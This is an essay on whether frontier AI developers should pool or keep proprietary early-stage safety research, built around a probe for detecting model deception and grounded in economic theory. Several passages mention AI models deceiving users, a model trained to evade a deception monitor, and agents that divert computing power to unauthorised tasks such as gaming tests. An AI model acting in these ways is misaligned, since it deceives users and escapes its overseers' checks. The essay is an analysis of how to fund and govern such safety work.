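# Open pooling or proprietary development of early-stage AI safety research

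## What can be pooled and what it means to own it

AI safety research is work to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to limit the harm when they do not. Much of it takes place inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and each decides what to do with the safety methods its researchers find. A company can pool a method, which means letting everyone who works on the problem use and improve it, or keep it proprietary and develop it alone.

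Suppose a team at a frontier developer has built a promising probe for detecting when a language model is deceiving its users. The probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes as it writes to estimate whether the output is a lie. It worked on staged lies from the one model the team had available, but nobody knows whether it will work on next year's model. The company could publish the probe. Outsiders might then find its flaws within weeks, and rivals might build it into their products for free. The company could instead share the probe with a few rivals under an agreement that keeps it among them. Or it could keep the probe secret, run it on its own models and sell customers a system that lies less often.

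The doubts about the probe are realistic. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), researchers built probes for particular types of deception and tested them on synthetic examples. The probe built for a given type ranked among the top three at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. For several types, many different probes did well, which suggests that they partly detect a general intent to deceive. Most of the results came from one small model, all were in English, and the researchers say it is unclear whether such probes would work on systems that plan over many steps and use tools. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a deeper problem. Models that deceive strategically still mostly write out their intent in their reasoning, so a monitor can catch them by reading the text, without a probe. Other lies may leave no internal trace. If a system merely retrieves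 a stored answer that happens to be false, the retrieval need not differ from that of a true answer.

Early-stage safety research develops methods for making AI systems safe when nobody yet knows how useful those methods are, what they will cost or where they are best applied. (Capability research makes AI models able to do more.) Economists separate measurable risk, where people can list the outcomes and put probabilities on them, from fundamental uncertainty, where they can do neither. The economist Richard Nelson wrote in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006) that innovators in many cases "did not even imagine the path that actually unfolded". Knowledge at this stage is usually distributed among many people, and nobody has all of it. The team knows how its own probe performed, but a rival may know that a similar probe failed on a larger model, and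 a university group may have a cheaper way to train such probes.

Probes belong to interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model to explain its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Research on overseeing systems that outperform their overseers looks for ways people can check work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. Evaluations test what a model can do, including whether it has dangerous abilities, and how it tends to behave. These lines of work differ in age. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats RLHF as an established technique that companies now refine gradually, and dates serious work on the inner circuits of neural networks to only about five years earlier. A small improvement to RLHF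 is therefore seldom early-stage research in the sense meant here, while a new kind of probe usually is.

### Four things a company can share

The company with the probe has several decisions to make about sharing, because it can release some products of the research without the others.

- **Ideas and results.** These include the design of the probe, its scores, and the designs that failed before it. A rival that never hears of the failures may pay to repeat them.
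- **Code and tools.** A competent group could rebuild the probe from a written description, but it would lose time and might introduce errors that make a good method look bad.
- **Data on failures.** Records of models deceiving people, in tests and in ordinary use, let others check the probe against lies that nobody staged. They may also contain customers' conversations and embarrass the company, which makes them harder to release than a paper.
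- **Access to models and computing power.** Anyone who wants to run the probe on a frontier model needs to read that model's internals, and needs the hardware to do it.

Access and computing power differ in kind from the rest. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues distinguish public goods from private goods, such as an oil reserve; club goods, such as a satellite network, which can serve many users but can also exclude people; and common goods, such as ocean fish, which are open to all but can run out. They find that the knowledge from safety research often behaves as a public good. Computing power, research money and skilled people do not, because one project's use leaves less for the next and whoever controls them can refuse access.

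A commons is a resource that a group shares and governs by its own rules, rather than through private owners or the state. A group that pools computing power needs rules about whose experiment runs first. Pooled results don't require such rules, since nobody can use up a result, but people do need some reason to keep contributing them.

### Means and degrees of ownership

In practice, owning a piece of research means being able to stop others from using it. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention, usually for twenty years, in return for a public description of it. Trade secret law protects valuable information for as long as its holder takes care to keep it confidential, though a rival that discovers it independently may use it. A contract binds the people who sign it, such as employees, licensees and customers. A company can also exclude others by controlling a model's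 weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. If it alone holds the weights, it decides who may look inside the model, so outsiders could read every detail of a published probe and still be unable to run it on that model.

Discoveries about how models work may not stay free to use by default, even though courts hold as a general principle that nobody can own a fact of nature. In his early work, Nelson assumed that basic science could not be owned, but he later conceded that he was wrong. He describes a patent on an antibody that recognises stem cells, a research tool with no direct use in treating disease. The patent also claimed "other antibodies" that pick out the same target, which in effect gave the holder the target itself. A patent on every method of reading deception from a model's internals would have a similar reach, though it is uncertain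 whether an AI company could obtain one.

Property rights in a body of knowledge become firm when the holder can effectively exclude others from it, through patents, secrecy, contracts or control of something needed to use it. None of these methods excludes others completely. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1962 analysis of invention is still the usual starting point for economists, observed that using information productively tends to reveal at least part of it, and that employees carry it from firm to firm. Appropriation, an innovator's capture of the returns from its own research, is therefore normally partial.

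A company has several options between full publication and secrecy. It may publish late, publish a result without the code, or share the result only with a limited set of members, which is called club sharing. Safety hoarding means withholding useful safety research for commercial reasons. The definition includes the motive because a company may also withhold a finding because it is dual-use, meaning that it helps safety but also helps capability research or misuse. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures advance capabilities and that others need advanced capabilities to work, so dual-use findings are unlikely to be rare. An outsider who sees only that a company has published nothing cannot tell which motive it had.

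### Open safety research and open model weights

Publishing a detection method does not give anyone a model, but debates about "openness" in AI often conflate publishing safety research with releasing model weights. Once a company releases weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, including by training away its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies.

Developers can share safety research without releasing their models' weights. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described an early form of RLHF in a joint paper in 2017, and both companies have since kept the weights of their flagship models private. A developer could also release a model's weights while saying little about how it tested the model or which attempts at safety training failed.

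Probe research is still linked to open weights in practice, because a probe has to read a model's internals and outsiders can study probes only on models whose internals they can access. The experiments in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* used Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Google and Meta had released. Open weights let more people do this research, but on models that may differ from frontier models in the respects that matter. A developer can also give selected researchers access to the internals of a closed model. Someone who thinks releasing powerful weights is reckless can therefore favour publishing the probe, and the arguments about weights do little to settle whether the company should publish it.

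### Why companies produce too little knowledge and waste some of it

Nelson in 1959 and Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, set out the basic economic problem. Information is expensive to produce but cheap to pass on, so once it exists, it is best given to everyone who can benefit, for no more than the cost of transmission. But a company that gives its findings away earns nothing from them directly, and much of the benefit spills over to others who did not pay for the research. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) notes that these spillovers raise the return to society but not to the company. Companies therefore do less research than would be worthwhile. If they exclude others to earn a return, people who could have used the finding go without.

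Suppose that getting the deception probe to work costs $10 million and copying it costs nothing. Companies A and B would each gain $6 million from using it, and the smaller company C would gain $2 million. The gains total $14 million, so the research is worth doing.

| What happens (figures in $ million) | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does the research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A pays and publishes | −4 | +6 | +2 | +4 |
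| A pays and sells licences at 6 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| A pays, keeps the probe secret and wins 5 of business from B and C | +1 | −3 | −2 | −4 |
| All share the cost (4.5, 4.5 and 1) and the probe | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1 | +4 |

Publication gives the three companies their best total, but A would lose $4 million by funding the research and publishing it. B or C would also lose by paying for the research alone, so each company waits for another to do it. Licensing gets the research done, but C will not pay $6 million for a probe worth $2 million to it, so it goes without one that would cost nothing to supply. A could cut the price to $2 million and sell to both, but would then only break even. Secrecy also gets the research done and leaves A ahead, but the three together end up worse off than if no one had done the research, because the $5 million of business only moves from one company to another.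 Sharing the cost recovers the full gain, provided that C does not free-ride. If A and B would go ahead at $5 million each and publish anyway, C does better to contribute nothing.

The table counts only the companies. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, expect companies to underinvest in benefits to people who are not their customers. Suppose that each company using the probe spares outsiders $3 million of harm. Outsiders then avoid $9 million of harm if A publishes the probe, compared with $3 million if A keeps it secret, but neither amount appears in A's accounts.

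The licensing row is also too optimistic. Arrow noticed that a buyer cannot know what information is worth until he has it, and once he has it he has no need to pay. B would be foolish to spend $6 million on a probe it had not tried on its own models, but it cannot try the probe without first having it. A confidentiality agreement helps, though B's researchers cannot forget what they have seen.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose output serves only as an input to other research. Its value to the next researcher is hard to predict, and its owner earns money from it mainly by keeping others from using it, which slows their work. He also thought that companies would avoid research because it is risky, and that the best private remedy was a large corporation with many projects, each small relative to its revenue. Today's largest developers fit that description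 well enough to absorb one failed probe, so his argument about risk applies less to them than his argument about spillovers.

This reasoning does not apply equally to all AI safety research. Companies have good reason to fix faults that customers notice. Trout gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, and argues that a company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Trout sees the shortfall in exploratory research with high initial costs, and in work on rare catastrophes, which brings no dependable commercial advantage. As evidence, the article cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority, but a survey of opinion does not measure the shortfall. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the article's proposed remedy, compulsory insurance,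 although the reasoning about spillovers is conventional and does not depend on that interest.

The reward for secrecy is uncertain too. Askell and colleagues accept that a company can profit from being first if it patents its innovations or keeps them secret, but they add that later entrants can build on the front-runner's research and sometimes do better because they waited. The $5 million that A wins from its rivals could be close to nothing in practice, and then the prospect of keeping the research to itself would not lead A to do it.

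Nelson came to find the market-failure account too narrow because it explains universities and public laboratories only as remedies for what markets do badly. These institutions have their own working traditions, including making findings fully public. He also thought that he and Arrow had been too ready to treat uncertainty as well-defined probabilities. The table has the same fault, since it credits A with a $6 million gain from a probe that may not work.

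Arrow partly addressed the case where nobody can fill in such a table. He argued that at the start of a line of research there is little basis for preferring one approach to another, so it is better to try many and drop the weaker ones as evidence accumulates. Each decision about what to try next should draw on everything anyone has learned so far, which requires information to flow freely between projects. Competing firms left to themselves will not allow this. His remedy was for governments and other bodies outside the profit system to pay for research. The economists Darcy Allen and Jason Potts have described another possibility, the innovation commons, in which people temporarily pool information about the uses, costs and problems of a new technology.

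## The case for a commons while uncertainty is high

Nelson and Arrow attributed the shortage of research to market failure, which leaves intellectual property or government money as the remedy. Allen and Potts (2016), in *How innovation commons contribute to discovering and developing new technologies*, argue that the people already working on a new technology can also agree on rules for pooling what they know, a possibility they say economists missed. Knowledge about the technology benefits this small group long before it benefits the whole world. Allen and Potts build on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who documented shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had governed successfully for generations. Many economists had assumed that herders who shared a pasture would ruin it unless someone privatised it or the state took control.

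An innovation commons for the deception probe would consist mostly of reports on which lies the probe catches, which honest answers it flags by mistake and how much it slows a model down. The probe's design would be only a small part of the pool.

### Why markets and companies handle scattered knowledge badly

Allen and Potts start from fundamental uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from measurable risk in 1921. They also start from the premise that knowledge is scattered among many people, who learned it by trial and error. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but would struggle to write it down. Each piece is often worth little until someone combines it with the others.

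Suppose one group has noticed that a lie-detection probe mistakes jokes for lies. Another group has a good way to collect lies that weren't staged. An engineer somewhere else has learned, mostly by trial and error, where in a large model to attach a probe. None of them has a working lie detector. They might have one between them, but they don't know it because none of them knows what the others have found.

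Markets often solve problems of this kind, but they work less well for early research findings whose uses are still unknown. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that when knowledge is dispersed, "prices can act to coordinate the separate actions of different people". A manufacturer who sees the price of copper rise will use less copper without needing to know why it has become scarce. Copper has a price because people already trade it for known uses. Nobody trades the observation that a probe misclassifies jokes as lies, and its price could reflect its value only after someone had worked out what to do with it. Arrow noticed that a buyer cannot judge information before seeing it, and the problem here is worse because the seller cannot judge it either.

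A company could try to do without the market by employing everyone who matters. Allen and Potts argue that this often fails because the company cannot tell whether the missing part lies inside its own boundaries, and because what one of its teams knows does not automatically reach the others. To see how much the boundary can matter, suppose that 20 research groups work on probes and that a good detector needs three findings, each held by a different group, with every combination of groups equally likely. A company that employs 5 of the groups has a less than 1% chance of holding all three findings, while a pool that includes 15 groups has about a 40% chance. The assumption that the findings are spread at random favours the pool, since a company that has hired the best groups will do better. A company may also communicate better internally than 15 independent groups would.

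Allen and Potts argue that governments have a similar difficulty, because public science directs researchers towards chosen goals and nobody yet knows which goals to choose. *Governing the innovation commons* (Potts, 2018) adds an argument about contracts that draws on the economist Oliver Williamson. Someone who invests in work that is useful only with a particular partner's work depends on that partner's good behaviour afterwards. The engineer who spends six months adapting a probe to another company's model has this problem. A contract could protect the engineer if the two sides could list what might happen, but under fundamental uncertainty they cannot. Potts therefore treats early innovation as a problem of knowledge, contracting and collective action at once, and concludes that a common pool is often an efficient way to organise it.

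Allen and Potts argue only that a pool may cost less to run than a market or a company while uncertainty is high. They do not measure those costs. Their evidence is case studies, which they call preliminary, of places such as hackerspaces (shared workshops where hobbyists build things together) and of the early days of windsurfing and Australian wine. People tend to study communities that produced something, so the cases are little help in estimating how often a pool forms and produces nothing.

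### Why the pool is expected to be temporary

When an innovation commons succeeds, its members have less reason to keep pooling information. Once they have learned where the probe works and what it costs to run, a company can estimate the return on developing it, raise money and hire people. Companies plan well when expectations are stable, and Allen and Potts expect them to outcompete the commons from that point. The commons may then disband or become something else, such as an industry association, but the information its members gathered keeps its value.

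Either a private company or a public body could take over a technology from the pool. Some technologies develop better in public laboratories and others in start-ups. Nobody knows at the outset which kind a new technology will be, but the pool helps people find out. If probes turned out to be cheap to build but customers trusted only an independent tester, a public body might be the natural choice to take them over.

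Members also have a reason to leave before the pool has served its purpose. Allen and Potts note, again following Knight, that uncertainty is an entrepreneur's main obstacle but also the source of profit, because with perfect knowledge everyone would seize every opportunity at once. The member who first sees how the parts fit together therefore gains most by saying nothing and starting a company, so pools may tend to break up shortly before their most valuable finding becomes common knowledge.

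Allen and Potts qualify this account. They think some technologies are best kept in the commons to guard against enclosure, which here means that private owners or the state take control of something people used to share. Early choices can lock a technology into one path, and an owner will tend to choose the path that suits its existing business. Developers of open-source software have kept their code in common partly to prevent this. A company that owned the only good probe might develop it to catch the lies that annoy its customers, and drop research on rarer and more dangerous lies. Allen and Potts also see a risk in keeping a technology in the commons for a long time, because the members can become an interest group that protects its own position.

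The other qualification is that a new technology may have hidden harms that take decades to surface, and these do the most damage when they appear after companies have invested heavily. Many people who run small trials and compare notes can find these harms sooner and more cheaply than a full launch would. Suppose that training a model against the probe gradually teaches the model to lie in ways the probe misses. Ten groups that pooled their long-run results might notice this while the probe was still experimental. A company that had already promised customers an honest model would notice it late and have reasons not to disclose it.

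These qualifications make the theory more plausible but harder to test. If the theory allows a commons to last for a few years or several decades, almost any history is consistent with it, and Allen and Potts give no rule for telling when all the hidden costs are known.

Their comparison with natural resources helps somewhat. Fisheries and pastures can stay in common ownership indefinitely because each year's weather brings new uncertainty. Most technologies, such as the steam engine, become less uncertain because what people learn about them stays true. Safety methods could follow either pattern. If every new generation of models raises doubts about whether last year's probe still works, there would be a lasting reason to pool probe results. If a probe that works on one generation usually works on the next, that reason would fade and the usual sequence would apply.

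### Rules against free riders and opportunists

A pool has to deal with free riders, who take without contributing, and opportunists, who exploit other members' trust. Allen and Potts say an innovation commons often has to exclude some people and needs rules for screening members and punishing both kinds of behaviour, though they leave the details to others.

Imagine that ten groups each have a set of probe results. Each group must spend $100,000 to document its set properly, and each set is worth $30,000 to every other group. If all ten contribute, each spends $100,000 and receives results worth $270,000. But if a group can read everything without contributing, it receives the same $270,000 and spends nothing, so each group does best to let the others do the work. If only contributors can read the results, a group gains $170,000 by joining and nothing by staying out. This rule works only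 if the pool is large enough. A group that expects four others to contribute comes out $20,000 ahead by joining, but one that expects only three loses $10,000.

Ostrom identified eight principles that long-lasting commons tend to follow. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates them and applies them to the resources people use to build AI, including data, computing power, models and evaluation methods. The right-hand column below gives an example of what each principle might mean for a pool of probe results.

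| Ostrom's principle | In a pool of probe results |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Members know which results belong to the pool and who may read them |
| Rules that fit local conditions and match benefits to contributions | A company that uses every probe owes more results than a small university group |
| Collective choice | The people who must follow the rules can help to change them |
| Monitoring | Members, or people accountable to them, check that reported scores hold up |
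| Graduated sanctions | A late report brings a warning, and repeated withholding brings suspension |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A small panel decides who found a result first |
| Freedom to organise | Governments allow rivals to share results on these terms |
| Nested layers | Specialists run their own small pools inside a larger one |

Monitoring is probably the hardest of these for a pool of knowledge. Fishermen can see one another's boats and weigh the catch. But if a company tests twelve probes and reports only the three that worked, the other members can't see that anything is missing, and the nine failures may have been what they most needed. Reputation helps in small groups that meet often, and Allen and Potts report that hackerspaces rely on it heavily. They also find that hackerspaces seem to have clear group boundaries, rules made by their members and fairly flat hierarchies.

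Knowledge also differs from fish in that nobody can use it up. Garrido-Merchán, drawing on Ostrom's later work with Charlotte Hess, argues that Ostrom's principles protect the work of maintaining it. Copying a dataset leaves it intact, but documenting, hosting and checking it takes labour that people could spend on something else. A commons that "lets members take without contributing" is therefore unstable even when its contents are inexhaustible. Simcoe, in *Governing the Anticommons*, applies the eight principles to the organisations that set technical standards. He finds that shared technologies, whose owners tend to exclude too many people, call for institutions similar to those for natural resources, whose users tend to consume too much.

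The innovation commons that Allen and Potts describe differs from publication because it has members and must be able to exclude others. If it published everything at once, it would lose its main way of getting people to contribute. Their theory therefore supports club sharing at least as directly as it supports open release. In *Social Welfare Gains from Innovation Commons*, Potts, Torrance and colleagues (2021) define the term more loosely, as repositories of freely accessible information and data, which lower the cost of the next advance for anyone who wants to attempt it. Free access spreads the benefit further, but contributors then need some reason to contribute other than access.

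### Free researchers early and directed researchers late

In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) reach a similar timetable through a separate argument about when research should move from universities to companies. They set aside spillovers and assume that a company can buy and fully own an idea at any stage, so their argument would hold even without the problems that worried Nelson and Arrow.

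In their model, a product goes through a series of stages and earns nothing unless all of them succeed. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical line of work, which may lead to the next stage, or an alternative line, which cannot. The scientist finds out which line is more appealing only after starting. A university lets the scientist choose, whereas a company insists on the practical line. Scientists dislike being overruled, so the company has to pay them more.

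Let α be the chance that a free scientist happens to prefer the practical line, and p the chance that the practical line succeeds. V is the value of reaching the next stage, R is what the scientist could earn in another profession, and z is the extra pay that would make up for having to do the less appealing work. The company overrules the scientist with probability 1 − α, so it pays R + (1 − α)z, while the university pays R. With one scientist, the expected gains are:

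- company: pV − R − (1 − α)z
- university: αpV − R

The university saves (1 − α)z in wages and gives up (1 − α)pV in expected results. The factor 1 − α appears on both sides because the two institutions differ only when the scientist would rather do something else. It cancels, and the university is the better place for the research when

**z > pV.**

Suppose R is $100,000, z is $200,000, α is 0.8 and p is 0.25. The company then pays $140,000 and the university pays $100,000. The expected gains depend on how much the next stage is worth.

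| Value of reaching the next stage | Company's expected gain | University's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $540,000 | −$5,000 | +$8,000 |
| $800,000 | +$60,000 | +$60,000 |
| $4,000,000 | +$860,000 | +$700,000 |

In the first row only the university finds the research worth doing. In the last row wages hardly matter, and it is worth having someone make sure the scientist works on the practical line. V is small at early stages because so much can still go wrong. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug worth $10 billion that must pass ten stages. If the last nine have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, completing the first stage is worth only about $10 million. They prove that, in their model, it is never best to have a company do an earlier stage and a university do a later one.

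The result depends on how much scientists value their freedom. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Scott Stern of young biologists with several job offers, which found pay differences of roughly 20–30% between jobs with and without some scientific freedom. If a company has to pay 25% more than a university, free scientists must choose the practical line of research more than 80% of the time for a university to make a stage worthwhile when a company cannot. That is a demanding requirement when nobody is sure what the practical line is. Aghion and colleagues argue that the observed pay difference understates the true one, because scientists who would never work for a company do not appear in the data, and because companies also have to pay supervisors.

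Moving research to companies too early can also reduce the chance that it succeeds. In an eight-stage example where each employer decides how many scientists to hire, the best plan keeps the first three stages in universities and succeeds 7.8% of the time. If companies take over after the first stage, the success rate falls to 4.4%, because they hire few scientists for work so far from a payoff. These numbers exaggerate the effect because the example sets academic wages at zero, which lets universities hire without limit.

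Aghion and colleagues then consider that the alternative line may itself be useful. A scientist who explores it may open up new lines of research, which a company would not pursue because they are even further from a product. If a detour in the example above has a 5% chance of opening two new lines worth $1 million each, it is worth $100,000 on average. This raises the value of V above which the company is the better choice from $800,000 to $1.2 million. For the probe, a researcher told to improve its accuracy might become curious about why models represent deception as they do, and the answer could matter more than the improved accuracy.

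In the model, a university differs from a company because its scientists choose their own work. Publication of university results is a separate assumption, so none of this is an argument for openness as such. A company could let its safety researchers choose their own topics but forbid them to publish, and a government laboratory could assign every topic and publish everything. Choice of topic and freedom to publish are linked to some extent in the labour market, since Stern also found lower pay in jobs that encourage publication. A developer that lets its researchers publish may be able to hire them for less.

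A company can give its researchers some of the freedom they would have at a university. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which have let some employees spend a day a week on their own ideas, but doubt that this replaces academic freedom, because the company can always take the day back and has more reason to do so as a project nears the market. For the same reason, the freedom of a safety team at a frontier developer would be least secure when its work became commercially valuable.

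### What the argument would need to cover AI safety

Neither Allen and Potts nor Aghion and colleagues wrote about AI safety, so applying their reasoning to it is an inference. Garrido-Merchán writes about AI in general, not safety specifically, and proposes the "collective and self-organized stewardship of AI-relevant resources" as an alternative to control by companies or regulators. Examples include publicly funded computing centres in the United States and Europe, and BigScience, a collaboration that trained openly licensed language models on public supercomputers. Garrido-Merchán calls the idea that such resources behave like Ostrom's commons an "organizing wager".

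The inference holds only if useful knowledge about a safety method is scattered among people who do not already work together. If one developer's staff knew nearly everything worth knowing about probes, a pool would mostly transfer that developer's knowledge to its rivals. Others must also be able to act on the knowledge. Outsiders need computing power to test what they read, and Garrido-Merchán lists the shortage of it among the main obstacles to an AI commons.

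The case for pooling a method holds only while there is real uncertainty about that method. Allen and Potts expect commons to form and dissolve in many parts of an economy at once, wherever uncertainty is highest. A commons is therefore not ruled out just because the AI industry has outgrown its hobbyist stage and its largest companies have customers and investors. A new kind of probe could belong in a pool even if RLHF no longer does.

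Contributors need a reason to contribute. The hobbyists in Allen and Potts's account enjoy the work, and some hope to find a business opportunity. Academic safety researchers have comparable motives, since they want to solve the problem and receive credit for it. A frontier developer, which already has a business, would gain from reading the others' results. It would probably contribute if access required it, but less readily if it expected to compete on the honesty of its models. It could also claim to be open while withholding what mattered most, a practice that Garrido-Merchán and others call openwashing.

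Finally, disclosure has to do little harm. The rules that Ostrom and her successors describe protect a pool from members who take too much or give too little. They were not designed for information that someone could use to harm people outside the group, and the model of Aghion and colleagues does not include this kind of harm from publication. A list of lies that a probe fails to catch would help a developer repair the probe, but it would also help someone train a model to evade it. Restricting membership reduces this danger but can leave the pool without findings it needs. In the earlier calculation, 15 groups were far more likely than 5 to hold all the findings needed for a good detector, but 15 groups also have more people who could leak the list.

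## The case for developing safety methods inside companies

A company that develops a deception probe itself can pay people to finish it, run it on a model whose internals outsiders can't access, and learn from customers whether it works. A pool of volunteers would struggle to do any of this. Supporters of proprietary development also argue that a careful developer with a lead in safety can use that lead to make the whole industry more careful.

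### Returns that pay for more research

A probe needs continued work as long as new models keep appearing. If that work costs $4 million a year, a pool has to persuade its members to contribute the money every year. A company with 40 customers who each pay an extra $150,000 a year for a more honest model collects $6 million a year and can fund the team from that revenue, without seeking contributions.

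The legal scholar Jonathan Barnett thinks nearly all expensive innovation works this way. In *The Illusion of the Commons*, Barnett (2010) responds to writers who noticed that music, software and science continue despite widespread copying, and concluded that society could do without much of its intellectual property. He thinks these writers tend not to ask where the revenue comes from.

Barnett models a commons in which rational innovators share what they know and rely on reputation to keep one another contributing. This saves them the cost of negotiating licences. But reputation does not deter someone who plans to use the others' knowledge once and leave. It also becomes less effective as the group grows, the work needs more capital, the results become more valuable, and members differ more in what they can contribute. Barnett then surveyed markets that make little use of intellectual property.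 Wherever he found economically significant innovation, he also found some other restriction on access.

He argues that innovators with similar resources still often exchange knowledge freely, in a "sharing core". They surround it with a "property perimeter" of patents, contracts, technical barriers or other restrictions, which lets them sell something that others cannot copy.

Barnett's three case studies are craft guilds, academic research and open-source software, which he chose because other writers cite them as the best evidence for a commons. Academic research is the most relevant to early-stage safety research, because university scientists also explore questions whose uses nobody knows yet. Open-source software resembles sharing tools, such as code for training probes, more than discovering new methods. Guilds are probably the least relevant, because masters mostly taught apprentices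 established skills.

Allen and Potts also expect pools to dissolve as an industry matures, but they attribute this to falling uncertainty, while Barnett attributes it to rising stakes and capital requirements. These changes usually happen together, so we cannot tell from most industries which one matters. Frontier AI may be an exception, since developers spend billions of dollars while nobody knows which safety methods will work. In that situation, Allen and Potts's reasoning favours a pool for new methods, whereas Barnett's suggests that a pool without barriers around it would fail.

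Barnett's argument only partly supports keeping the probe secret, however. Frontier developers are few and have broadly similar resources, which by his own criteria makes sharing among them easier. They also already have a property perimeter, because they control their models' weights and charge for access. Someone has to own something that earns money, but that can be the model rather than the safety method, so a developer could share its probe results inside that perimeter and still have a product to sell.

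Private returns are also a poor measure of safety research's value. In the earlier example, Company A profited from its secret probe only by taking business from its rivals.

A company also doesn't have to spend the money it earns from safety on more safety work. Trout puts OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 at over $5 billion, roughly 150% of its revenue, so investors, who wanted rapid growth, were covering much of the cost. More data and computing power improve a model's capabilities fairly reliably, and Trout expects companies to go back to spending on them whenever work on a fault such as hallucination stalls. A profitable probe would enlarge the company's budget, but the safety team would have to compete for its share.

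### Models, computing power and know-how

Some safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, whose internals outsiders usually cannot inspect. A team inside a frontier developer can test a probe on a model before release, ask the people who trained the model for help if the probe fails, and change the training if the probe finds a problem. Much of the knowledge this work requires is tacit and hard to acquire without having trained such a model.

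This is a strong argument for running the experiments inside companies but a weaker one for keeping the results there, because a developer can run the probe on its own model and publish what it learns. Outsiders' lack of access is also partly the developers' choice. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, suggests giving external researchers less restricted access to frontier models, including the full text of a model's reasoning, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. The need for access justifies secrecy only where publishing a result would reveal something else the developer has good reason to protect, such as details of its model's training.

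Secrecy also leads companies to repeat one another's work. Suppose four developers can each try one of four approaches, and only one approach works. If they divide the approaches among themselves, they are certain to find it. If each picks at random without telling the others, there is a 32% chance that all of them miss it, with the same number of attempts. The LessWrong post points out that outsiders, who also have to guess, may repeat a company's work or avoid an obvious topic because they assume that some company has it covered.

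Repeating work at different companies has some value. According to the post, a team that develops a method itself may understand it better and apply it more skilfully. Independent replication also catches errors, but only when someone can compare the results. If two companies secretly run the same experiment and get opposite answers, both will remain confident because neither knows about the other's result.

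### Customers who pay for reliable systems

Competition can lead companies to make their models safer without help from regulators or any concern for the public, at least by reducing the everyday faults that customers notice. Trout points out that businesses are slow to adopt unreliable models in areas such as core financial work, and that public benchmarks let buyers compare how often models hallucinate. A developer that reduced its model's everyday lies could demonstrate the improvement and charge for it.

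Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would fall on everyone than for protection against ordinary errors in their own business. If a probe lowered the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one in 100,000, its expected benefit would be $10 million a year. A business that would bear a millionth of the damage would gain $10 of this, and a thousand such businesses would gain $10,000 in total. If the probe also saved each of them $5,000 a year in ordinary errors, together they would save $5 million. A developer choosing what to improve will therefore work on ordinary errors, even though the protection against catastrophe is worth twice as much to society.

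Customers who care about everyone's safety may not reward secrecy either. They should be as pleased when a vendor gives its probe to a rival as when the vendor uses it, provided the risk falls by the same amount, so they have a reason to prefer vendors that publish.

Some AI faults that bother customers are also early signs of catastrophic risk. An agent that uses its owner's computing power for unauthorised tasks costs the owner money, and the same tendency in a more capable agent could be dangerous. Companies that fix such faults for commercial reasons will catch some of these signs. They are less likely to catch a model that behaves well until the stakes are high, because customers will have no faults to report before then.

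The survey of machine learning experts that Trout cites used two versions of its question about safety research, one of which included biased AI among the examples. The share who wanted more priority for safety was nearly the same in both, but fewer chose "much more" when biased AI was included. Trout infers that rare catastrophes are the more neglected problem, and the difference offers a little evidence for that.

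Reputation complicates this case because buyers often judge the industry as a whole. Trout notes that business customers in particular find it hard to assess what a complex AI system might do once widely deployed. If one developer's model caused a serious accident, customers might lose confidence in all developers. Each developer would then benefit from its rivals' safety, and might share safety methods while keeping secret those that make models more capable. But it could also skimp on precautions and rely on its more careful rivals' reputation, which is the effect Trout emphasises.

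### What market prices can and cannot correct

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a different way in which markets might restrain unsafe AI. Firms give AI agents computing capacity. Each agent puts some of it into useful work and diverts the rest to a task its owner did not authorise, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. It diverts capacity until a little more would be worth the same in either use:

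**m × (extra profit from useful work) = extra score from diversion**

Here m is the share of profit that people expect to keep, allowing for a disaster that would hit every firm. If the disaster has probability q and leaves a fraction ρ of income, then m = 1 − q(1 − ρ).

When agents divert more capacity, employees have less useful AI work to combine with their own, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to shift capacity back to it.

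The shared disaster weakens this effect. Diversion makes the disaster more likely, which reduces the expected profit from useful work, but the agent still gets its test score. If a disaster would destroy 20% of income, raising its probability from 1% to 10% lowers m from 0.998 to 0.98, so profit counts for about 2% less in the agent's choice. If it would destroy 80%, profit counts for about 7% less. When this feedback is strong enough, the same economy can end up with either a little diversion or a lot.

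Investors make the problem worse. Each is too small to affect the probability of a disaster, so they consider what they might lose but treat the risk as fixed. In Pinter's one-sector economy, firms therefore generally install too much AI capacity. In one numerical example, they choose 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for human welfare. With two sectors, however, firms may invest too little, because more AI in one sector can make useful work in the other more valuable and reduce total diversion.

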